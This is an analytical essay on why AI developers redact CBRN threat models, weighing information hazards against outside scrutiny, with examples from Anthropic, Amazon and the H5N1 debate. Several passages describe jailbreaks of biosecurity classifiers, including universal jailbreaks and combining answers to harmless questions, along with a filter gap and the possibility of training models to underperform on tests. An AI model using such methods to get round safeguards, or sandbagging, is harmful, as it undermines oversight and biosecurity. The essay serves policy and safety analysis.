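# Why AI developers withhold details of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models, and how outsiders could check their claims

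## What a CBRN threat model contains

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release to see whether they could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They publish their conclusion with the model, and for every model released to the public, they conclude that it is safe enough. They keep part of their reasoning secret because a full account of how an attacker might use the model could help an attacker. A biosecurity researcher or legislator who wants to check the conclusion can therefore see some test scores but only part of the reasoning.

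A threat model is the reasoning that links the tests to the verdict. It describes who might cause harm, by what route, what stops them now, and how an AI model could change that. Much of it depends on uplift, which is how much more an actor can achieve with the AI model than with the other tools available, in practice usually an internet search.

Readers have to assemble a threat model from several kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model report, also called a system card or model card, comes out with each new model and describes its safety tests and results. Anthropic also publishes a Risk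 Report every three to six months, which covers all its models together and compares their capabilities with their safeguards, such as classifiers that screen conversations. In May 2025 it published a separate report on how well its safeguards worked, and the Risk Reports now include that material.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, the first in the series, contains public summaries of two chemical and biological threat models. One concerns known weapons and goes with the threshold that Anthropic calls CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The other concerns novel weapons and goes with CB-2, which in February meant significant help to actors such as expert-backed teams, with potential damage far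 beyond that of COVID-19. (Anthropic has since rewritten CB-2 around whether a model can replace scarce specialists.)

### The seven parts

The table breaks the two February summaries into parts. "Named only" means that Anthropic mentions a part without the detail a reader would need to test it.

| Part | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Public detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or small groups intent on mass murder | Expert-backed teams, including secret weapons programmes | Filled in |
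| Resources | "Relatively modest" | "Moderate" | Named only |
| Route to harm | Known agents, above all biological ones with pandemic potential; months of work | An agent engineered to be worse than anything seen so far | Named only |
| Current obstacles | Lack of knowledge and skill | Difficulty of design and development | Named only |
| The model's contribution | Sustained guidance that lifts a novice towards expert level | Help like that of a team of world-class experts | Filled in for CB-1, in outline for CB-2 |
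| Safeguards in the way | Classifiers, vetting of exempt users, a bug bounty, protection against theft of the model | Monitoring of what the models can do | Largely filled in |
| Size of the harm | On the scale of past pandemics | Far beyond COVID-19 | Filled in, without a probability |

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, shows how much more specific the thin rows could be. The researchers had to define every part of their threat model before they could run an experiment. Their non-expert has generally passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the field. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the attacker works alone with $7,500. In the nuclear scenario, the attacker is a smuggler with $75,000. An attack counts only if it aims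 at 100 or more casualties, or at the successful transfer of nuclear material. The paper also lists the stages of each route, but only as headings such as acquisition, production and deployment. Readers can dispute a budget of $7,500 more easily than one described as "relatively modest".

There is some evidence about real actors, though a list of detected misuse leaves out anyone who wasn't caught. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven areas in which the company disrupted activity between December 2025 and August 2026.

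The obstacles are the most contested part of a threat model. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills and habits that are hard to write down, and if that knowledge is scarce enough, a chatbot's instructions will not get a novice very far. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial from 2024 in which some participants had Claude and others had only the internet. Claude made no measurable difference, but both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may hold novices back less than many had thought. The trial had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols, so it is weak evidence either way.

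*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex syntheses to build an explosive, using self-taught chemistry that a professional chemist would not consider exotic.

They document that he completed the syntheses, but they don't compare him with a professional chemist, so that comparison should not count as evidence here. The case weakens the general claim that amateurs fail in the lab, but explosives are very different from pathogens, so it doesn't settle whether amateurs would fail at biological work.

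Some of the missing detail on CB-2 did not exist, so even a reviewer with full clearance could not have read it. Anthropic wrote in February that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of which kinds of AI help would matter most for novel weapons.

### From threat model to release decision

The choice of actor determines who takes part in the tests. For known weapons, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, against 25% for the internet group, an uplift of 2.53 times. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the uplift was 1.70 times. For novel weapons, the participants were PhD-level experts, and Anthropic would consider the danger ruled out if their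 virology protocols averaged at least 1.8 critical errors. Protocols written with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.6. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also sorts its automated biology tests by the threat model they serve.

The next part of a threat model is the decision about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic had set its threshold for known weapons at an uplift ratio of 2.8, and Opus 4 scored below it. Every participant in the human trial also made critical errors. But the score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been above 2.8, and Deloitte's biosecurity staff saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards. It now applies them to any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, based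 mostly on automated tests, and it did not repeat the human trial for Opus 4.6.

A threshold of 2.8 makes sense only given a threat model's assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them fail today because they lack knowledge, and how much harm one more success would do. Without those assumptions, an outsider can redo the division but can't tell whether 2.8 was a sensible threshold.

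The same assumptions shape the safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many questions. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact. It worries less about jailbreaks that work briefly or make the answers worse. Anthropic concedes that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry on without the model, and that it is less confident in its safeguards in that case. Anyone who wanted to argue for the one-session view would need to know the stages of the work and where novices get stuck, because Anthropic's estimate of months is based on them.

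Outsiders need facts about deployment as well as the threat model's reasoning, because even a sound threat model doesn't establish whether the safeguards were switched on. The February assessment rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a gap in the protections during that period. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms.

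### Why most published work concerns biology

Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that frontier developers had published by July 2025 and found that all of them mentioned biological risk. It gives two reasons for the focus. First, a virus can spread far beyond its first target, unlike most other weapons. Second, falling prices for DNA synthesis and standard lab equipment have weakened the material barriers that used to protect people, so know-how now makes up a larger share of the remaining barrier.

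Anthropic gives chemical weapons less attention because it thinks an attacker would need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice. Its Risk Report analysis no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons because, it says, these depend more on access to materials than on knowledge. It still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) also has no radiological or nuclear category, and groups its tests for severe risks under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

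The Amazon study's results fit this ordering poorly. Gupta and colleagues collected attack plans from 527 participants or teams across all four domains, and experts graded them without knowing which had AI help. Uplift counted as material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its range, the difference was statistically significant, and both conditions held for plans written from scratch with the model and for existing plans revised with it. Only the radiological domain met these criteria, and biology showed the least uplift of the four.

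Nobody carried out the plans, and someone with a better radiological plan would still need to obtain the material. A pandemic could also do far more harm than a radiological attack. The result therefore doesn't justify giving biology a lower priority. It does support testing the other domains, since Amazon found the radiological effect by testing for it. The company then changed the model's training and content moderation, and the results of a retest were below the thresholds.

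### Where current models stand

Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 as a precaution. In February it said only that the models under its stronger safeguards "potentially" met the threshold, and described its uncertainty as high. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the CB-2 threshold had still not been crossed, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. Both statements can be true if such uplift falls short of what CB-2 requires, and the threat model is where Anthropic would specify exactly how it falls short.

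Anthropic reached the same two verdicts for the later Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, urges the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

OpenAI uses a different scale. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, published in July 2025, announced that the company would treat that product as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level that activates extra safeguards under its safety framework. The October addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists eight biological and chemical tests and a set of safeguards specific to that domain. Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, came with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's newsletter review of both documents, says Google could not rule out that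 the model had reached several of the company's frontier-risk thresholds.

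## Why published details could help an attacker

An attacker would most want to read the parts of a threat model that developers describe only briefly, especially the route to harm and the obstacles along it. A full account would show which weapons experts consider within reach, where amateurs usually fail, and which of those failures a chatbot can fix. Withholding these details also makes it harder for biosecurity researchers to find mistakes in the account.

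### Four routes from disclosure to harm

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It can also be a general idea, because a well-prepared person can work out the rest. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to create the risk.

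A published detail may supply an idea that an attacker lacks. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and readers worried that someone could make the same change to smallpox. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the dispute that followed. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published. Others thought it was useful because it showed that vaccines alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. A second group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable, in which case the paper revealed less than its critics feared.

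How much a detail helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker is missing. Lewis and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle in which one piece is less dangerous while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most dangerous. That piece may be skill at a technique rather than a scientific result. A threat model that describes where novices get stuck identifies the hard pieces. Stating that novices tend to fail at a certain stage only warns an attacker about it, but describing the advice that got test participants past that stage would show the attacker how to get past it too.

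Publishing a detail can also do harm when it is already public. An attacker has to search among countless ways to do damage, so pointing out the most promising few saves him work. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases. When the Geneva protocols publicly rejected biological weapons, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

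*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a non-peer-reviewed working paper from the US research organisation RAND, stresses a different part of the al-Qaeda story. It says the group's deputy leader started the anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications, and that the group copied methods from journal articles. The two accounts are compatible, since public alarm could have supplied the motive and the journals the methods. But the planned release never happened, so the case is better evidence that publicity can lead a group to start a programme than that publications can help the group complete one.

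A developer's threat model would be an unusually good guide to which attacks are most promising, because the developer has paid experts to compare the options and has test results to support their judgement. Secrecy can also help an attacker. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

Describing what a safeguard filter looks for also reveals something about what it ignores. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses an example from outside weapons research. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its output. Articles that had already passed the detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the team trained the detector on many of the new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to hand out detectors freely. The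 same reasoning applies to a classifier that screens conversations about pathogens, although saying only that such a classifier exists reveals very little.

Published test questions can do damage even without an attacker. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, so if a test and its answers are online, the next model may have memorised them. Its score then measures memory rather than skill, which is called benchmark contamination. On a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. This error can be dangerous, because once memorised answers have pushed the score near its ceiling, the score can't rise any further when the model's real ability does.

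A developer who knows the exact questions could also lower a model's score by training it to do badly on them while it still answered similar ones. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argues more generally that metrics become easier to game once people know them, but also that anyone who analyses a system without its metrics is likely to get a seriously incomplete picture. Contamination is a good reason to keep most of the questions private, and the answers to hard laboratory questions may be hazardous in themselves. But contamination doesn't justify withholding the scores, the pass mark or the argument for the pass mark.

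### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

All of this covers only the harm, and Bostrom says explicitly that his catalogue doesn't weigh the hazards of information against its benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to do that for security. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They ask the same about defenders, and also whether a fix exists, how many people would work on it, and how hard it would be to spread.

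The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those in the middle of the range of ability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". A secret state weapons programme may already know most of what a developer could tell it, and a complete beginner may not understand a technical account. The novice in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons is closer to the middle. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before chatbots could explain a research paper to a lay reader, and such help probably extends the zone to less skilled people.

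The risk of publishing depends on the number of likely attackers as well as their skill. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the attackers are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily discovered hazards widely, since the attackers probably know them already. But if the attackers are many and unskilled, most of them might never make even an easy discovery on their own.

How much published details help defenders depends largely on whether they can act on them. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically, so disclosing a flaw tends to favour defence. Disclosing details of a virus may not, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine against HIV. They add that a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will help attackers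 more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases. Their examples are mostly fake text and faked voices, so the conclusion doesn't transfer directly to weapons, though the same questions about what attackers and defenders can do with the information still apply.

The answers to those questions differ between parts of a CBRN threat model. Publishing details of the route to a weapon favours the attacker, because the public can't be protected against most pathogens the way software can be patched. But a developer can fix a gap in a classifier on its own servers if someone reports it.

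Secrecy can also make mistakes harder to find. In 2013, researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Because there was no known antidote, the journal let them publish without the genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues recount that this also limited the number of groups able to work on an antidote. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims, including the claim that existing antitoxins didn't work. An AI developer's private estimate of uplift could likewise overstate the danger, or it could understate it.

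### Kerckhoffs's principle

Many computer security experts would distrust the case for secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy steals the system. Only the key, which users can easily change, has to stay secret. On this view, an AI classifier that fails once people know how it works was never much good, and secrecy hides the weakness from everyone except the attackers who find it by trying.

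Hall and colleagues, who are computer security researchers, defend the principle but concede that a well-built system may be harder to attack if its design is also secret. They object to relying on secrecy, because it creates false confidence and keeps out the people who would have found the faults. They cite the example of anonymised data. Organisations published records that they believed nobody could trace to individuals, and stakeholders took the risk seriously only after others identified people in data from AOL and Netflix.

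The principle may not carry over from ciphers to classifiers, because a classifier has nothing that quite corresponds to a key. It learns from examples to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and its makers can't list in advance where it will make mistakes. Its trained parameters resemble a key in that they can stay secret while the general design is public. But every answer or refusal reveals something about which requests the classifier blocks, whereas a wrong guess at a good cipher's key reveals almost nothing about the right one. A retrained classifier may also keep making some of the same mistakes, while users of a cipher can replace a stolen key at once.

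The case for disclosing software flaws depends on easy repairs, but people disagree about how quickly a developer can repair a classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google has taken the view that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, disclosing a weakness in a classifier on a developer's own servers is more like disclosing an ordinary software flaw than like disclosing a weakness in a human population without a vaccine.

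They also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Both do this kind of research, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so they have an interest in more outside testing. Even so, the finding suggests that keeping a safeguard's design secret doesn't offer much protection by itself. Nobody has run the same test on the same safeguards with the design published, so the finding doesn't show that secrecy is worthless.

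Part of the principle still applies, as a rule for building and testing safeguards. A developer should assume that attackers know how its safeguards work, and should be able to report that they held up under that assumption. Any details it then keeps secret add an extra layer of protection. If publishing even the general design would make the safeguards ineffective, they depend on secrecy, which is a worrying weakness.

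Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy understands it, applies to defences, but much of a CBRN threat model describes an attack. Nobody can redesign the human immune system to meet that standard. The principle therefore gives no reason to publish the steps someone might use to make a pathogen, or the advice that helped test participants with those steps.

Hall and colleagues give a reason to publish a threat model's assumptions. They describe the threat model as part of a secure system's specification, from which users can learn which attacks the system should withstand, under what conditions, and which attacks it does not cover. The budget and level of education that the Amazon researchers set for their attackers are assumptions of this kind, and they contain no instructions.

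### When the details are already in the literature

Most of what a threat model contains may already be in textbooks and journals, but Bostrom argues that repeating it can still add to the risk, because repetition makes an idea more prominent. Shevlane and Dafoe go further and think a researcher should disregard both the existing literature and the chance that someone else will publish soon, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

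Their rule works well for unpublished findings. If ten laboratories each publish because the other nine might, they cause the outcome each thought was inevitable. The rule works less well for a method that has been in print for forty years, because withholding it now won't make it unavailable. Lewis and colleagues have a more useful test for such cases, which counts information as highly dangerous only if it gives someone significantly more power to do harm than widely available information already does.

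By that test, a developer has little reason to hide the fact that a well-known pathogen is dangerous, but a much better reason to hide its own selection from the literature. Experts have gone through the public sources, picked out what matters and watched novices try to use it. Even if each fact is public, the selection may be new, and it would spare an attacker the search. A developer that withholds a passage for this reason should be able to show a qualified reader, in each case, that the passage is a real selection and not just a list that any textbook would give.

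Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can be counterproductive, because a public dispute over whether information should have been released draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear. Developers can reduce this risk by deciding what to withhold before they write the public version.

### Two precedents from biology

The best-known case of late secrecy began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. The virus rarely infects people, but it has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

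The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both papers. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (December 2011), the board wanted the general conclusions published without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The request was not binding. Officials said they were working on a way to give the details securely to people with a legitimate need for them. Butler and Ledford reported in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that, besides misuse, the board feared full publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

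Three months later the board changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper after some scientific clarifications. Before the votes, both scientists had revised their papers, and the board had seen unpublished evidence about the virus in the wild and heard a classified security briefing.

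The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority considered Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the mutations soon, and feared that focusing on them might distract from mutations that mattered more in nature.

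In April, NIH director Francis Collins accepted the majority's advice. He wrote in his *Statement* on the NSABB review (2012) that the information had clear value for public health and had to reach the people who could use it.

The board kept to the principle of redaction even after its reversal, which people sometimes cite as proof that redaction doesn't work. It still held that details enabling a virus both lethal and airborne should stay out of Fouchier's paper. The plan for controlled access had failed, and in March 2012 the board was still calling for a workable way to share sensitive findings with those who needed them. It noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Without such a system, the findings could in practice be shared either with everyone or with almost nobody.

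The vote suggests that access to the details may not settle an argument about their danger. Eighteen experts read the same papers, questioned the same authors and heard the same briefing, and a third of them still disagreed with the rest about whether the data was dangerous. A developer makes the same kind of judgement when it says its details are too hazardous to publish, usually without publishing a vote or a minority opinion.

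The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* warned in December 2024 that such bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Nobody had made one, and the report estimated that it would take at least a decade. The scientists worked on the analysis privately before publishing it, and they called for nobody to create such organisms.

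In Bostrom's terms, the report spread a dangerous idea. But few people, if any, could have acted on it soon, so the immediate benefit to attackers was small. The benefit to defenders was unusually large, because some of the people most likely to build a mirror bacterium were well-meaning scientists already working towards one. They and the agencies that funded them could only stop if they knew the danger. Six years earlier, Lewis and colleagues had listed this drawback of secrecy, that people unaware of a danger are more likely to cause harm by accident. The warning also couldn't be limited to a short list of recipients, since nobody knew who might take up the work next.

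Publication may still have given the idea to someone who will use it when the technology matures. The decision to publish was reasonable, but it is too early to know whether it turned out well.

A CBRN threat model partly resembles both precedents. Governments and the public need to hear a developer's conclusion that its model could help a novice, just as they needed to hear the mirror-life warning, so that they can act. The test transcripts and the account of the route are closer to Fouchier's methods, which only some readers needed. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out in a guide to biological information risks on the Effective Altruism Forum that telling one key researcher sometimes secures nearly all the benefit while avoiding most of the risk. Confidential review and the disclosure tiers of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are based on the same reasoning.

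### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. The numbers are invented. Suppose that publishing a detailed threat model adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose also that the threat model contains a serious flaw, such as a kind of attacker that the safeguards don't allow for, and that finding and fixing it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If *q* is the chance that outsiders find the flaw because of the publication, and the developer then fixes it, the net change in risk is:

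1/100,000 − *q* × 1/10,000

The fix is worth ten times the cost of disclosure, so publishing breaks even when *q* is 10%.

| Chance that outsiders find the flaw | Risk added, per million | Average risk removed, per million | Net effect, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 5 worse |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | None |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 10 better |

Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous the details are but disagree about publishing them, because only one of them thinks outsiders are good at finding flaws.

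Whether publishing lowers the risk also depends on the alternatives. If confidential reviewers would catch the flaw 15% of the time, and publication would raise that to 20%, the extra five percentage points are too few to offset the risk that publication adds. If the developer repairs only half of the flaws that people report, a 20% chance of discovery gives only a 10% chance of repair. A shortened version may do better than publishing everything or nothing. Suppose it adds a tenth as much risk as the full text and gives outsiders a 5% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 10% for the full text. The short version would then lower the overall risk by 4 in a million, while the full text would leave it unchanged.

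Nobody has measured any of these inputs for a CBRN threat model. It may never be possible to measure the risk added by disclosure, since catastrophes are rare and attackers don't report what they have read. The value of a fix is almost as hard to measure, because it depends on how many people would have exploited the flaw and how many of them would have failed anyway.

The chance of discovery is easier to study. A developer could give outside experts a threat model with known errors in it and count how many they catch, with and without the sensitive passages. For flaws in safeguards, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are, and how long the developer takes to fix them. Such figures are scarce partly because OpenAI and Anthropic require confidentiality from participants in their reward programmes for CBRN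 jailbreaks. Anthropic's participants need its consent to disclose even flaws it has already resolved.

Reporting a jailbreak also doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

The calculation also covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe limit their own framework in the same way, but note that openness has other benefits, such as letting the public hold laboratories to account for the safety of their projects. Someone who values that accountability would need less than a 10% chance of discovery to justify publishing.

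Without measurements, institutions rely on structured judgement. The RAND researchers ask project teams to score a possible disclosure on five-point scales for probability and impact. The combined score determines whether the work proceeds freely, proceeds with limits on what the team may publish, or in rare cases stops. Teams assess the hazard before, during and at the end of a project, and an independent body can review their answers. The scores are still opinions, but two reviewers who reach different verdicts can see whether they disagree about how likely misuse is or how much damage it would do.

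## What developers publish and what they keep back

Several AI developers have a provisional rule for deciding which parts of a biological safety test to make public. It comes from *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published in March 2025 after discussions with experts. The rule is a recommendation and covers only biology. Developers differ a good deal in what they publish, and readers can't always tell when something is missing.

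### The industry's three tiers

| Tier | Who sees the material | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of the method, participants' background, models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, techniques for drawing out a model's full ability |
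| Private | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Weaknesses of specific models, training data, private test sets |

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. Even a published sample question may need the name of a virus blanked out.

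The right tier can also depend on the test result. Naming the models tested is normally good practice, but a developer may have reason not to name one that turns out to be easy to misuse. If that model is already public, the Forum in one place favours naming it so that outside security experts can help, but elsewhere advises against publishing a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

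Fully specified threat models belong within trusted networks, and the Frontier Model Forum wants those for threats of very high magnitude to stay mostly private even there. Pandemic pathogens are an obvious example, and Anthropic puts them first. The fewest outsiders would therefore see the threat models behind the most important safety decisions.

The public tier doesn't include even a summary of a threat model, so Anthropic's published summaries go further than the list requires. None of the tiers includes the score at which a result should cause concern. The Forum does want developers to publish the background of the people who took part in a test, and readers can infer something about the expected attacker from that.

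The Forum allows information about a weakness in a specific model to be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. It suggests no such date for threat models. That makes sense for the route to a weapon, which doesn't become harmless with time, but less sense for assumptions about an attacker's budget or education.

The experts disagreed about whether developers should publish one entry in the table, the methods testers use to get more out of a model. Giving a model tools or extra training often improves its performance, so a low score means little if testers hardly tried. Many of the experts wanted developers to publish these methods, but the Frontier Model Forum found too little consensus for that and listed the details as information to share with trusted networks. It suggests developers could still publish the number of hours they spent,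 so that readers could at least tell whether the testers had made a serious effort.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

The Frontier Model Forum reports, without adopting it as a rule, that some experts think developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that there is less to hide if the tests found no dangerous ability, and that outsiders need the evidence to check the claim. When a model does cross a capability threshold, the Forum says developers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk.

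If developers did both, their reports would become less detailed as their models became more dangerous, and the public would lose information just when the decision to release a model mattered most. Each step is reasonable on its own, since a dangerous result is riskier to publish than a harmless one.

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous can also involve hazardous material. The test may describe a dangerous task in detail that could help an attacker, even if today's model fails the task. There is therefore a stronger case for publishing the scores, how hard the testers tried and the reasoning about what the scores mean than for publishing the tasks themselves.

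Anthropic's conclusions that its models have not reached CB-2 are claims of this kind. Anthropic called its June 2026 conclusion much less clear than earlier ones. That strengthened both the case for letting outsiders see the evidence and the case for caution about the details, and the Forum's tiers don't resolve that conflict.

### The reasons Anthropic gives for redaction

Anthropic's omissions are the easiest to study, because the company publishes shortened versions of internal documents and says so. One of these, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), argues that the stronger protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, are good enough. According to an opening note, the internal version also contains proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that the company was still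 refining.

Only information that could help attackers is an information hazard. A company may have good reason not to publish unfinished analysis, but that is also where readers would expect to find the company's doubts. Because the note covers the whole document, readers can't tell whether a missing passage was dangerous, commercially valuable or just tentative.

The current policy has a different list. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic gives four grounds for redacting a Risk Report:

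- legal obligations, including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other parties
- intellectual property, such as technical details of models and training
- public safety, where someone could exploit the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals

Preliminary analysis is no longer on the list, but Anthropic could still redact it, because the company writes that its reasons "include but are not limited to" these four. Anthropic also has partial control over the legal ground, since it decides which contracts to sign. The policy's introduction gives training methods and the organisations Anthropic works with as examples of sensitive details, neither of which would be much use to someone trying to build a weapon.

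Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version, but says only that it will "aim" to justify each one briefly, often in very general terms. Readers will know that a passage is missing, but they may not learn enough to judge whether removing it was justified.

Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. An employee who thought a redaction hid something embarrassing rather than dangerous could object. The policy also requires outside reviewers to assess the redactions, but only in certain circumstances. It commits Anthropic to reporting noteworthy departures from the safeguards the company has described, such as the classifier gap it disclosed in August.

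### What the February Risk Report leaves out

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has ten marked redactions in its chapter on known chemical and biological weapons. All ten concern safeguards or ways around them.

| Subject | What the public can read | What Anthropic marked as removed |
|---|---|---|
| Users exempt from the classifiers | The company vets them manually. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them, apart from users of a product for cleared US government staff | Parts of the passages on vetting, on the other exemptions and on the criteria for judging risk |
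| Rewards for finding jailbreaks | Up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, with more than 100 active participants a month on average | Part of the passage |
| Searches for jailbreaks in circulation | Contractors look for jailbreaks and stolen credentials online, including on black markets | Part of the passage |
| Jailbreaks already found | Most appeared to make the model's answers worse | Part of the passage |
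| Ways an attacker could get lasting help | Seven of eight | All of one and part of another |
| Other safeguards | Nothing | One whole subsection and one recent change |

Public safety is the stated reason for eight of the ten redactions. The other two, which hide one way of getting help and one recent change to the safeguards, have no stated reason. The contents page also lists an entire appendix only as redacted, so readers can't tell whether it concerns weapons.

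The cuts fit the Forum's tiers reasonably well. Details of how a particular jailbreak affected a particular model belong in the private tier, and a full description of how Anthropic vets exempt users could help someone pass the vetting. Readers can still learn how many people have exemptions, including that one customer alone might account for 10,000 of them, which helps them judge the risk.

In May 2025, Anthropic described seven ways an attacker might get lasting help from a model. The seventh was to ask about apparently harmless topics and combine the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic listed that method eighth and redacted the seventh. Anthropic had either identified the redacted method in the meantime or left it out of the first list without a gap in the numbering.

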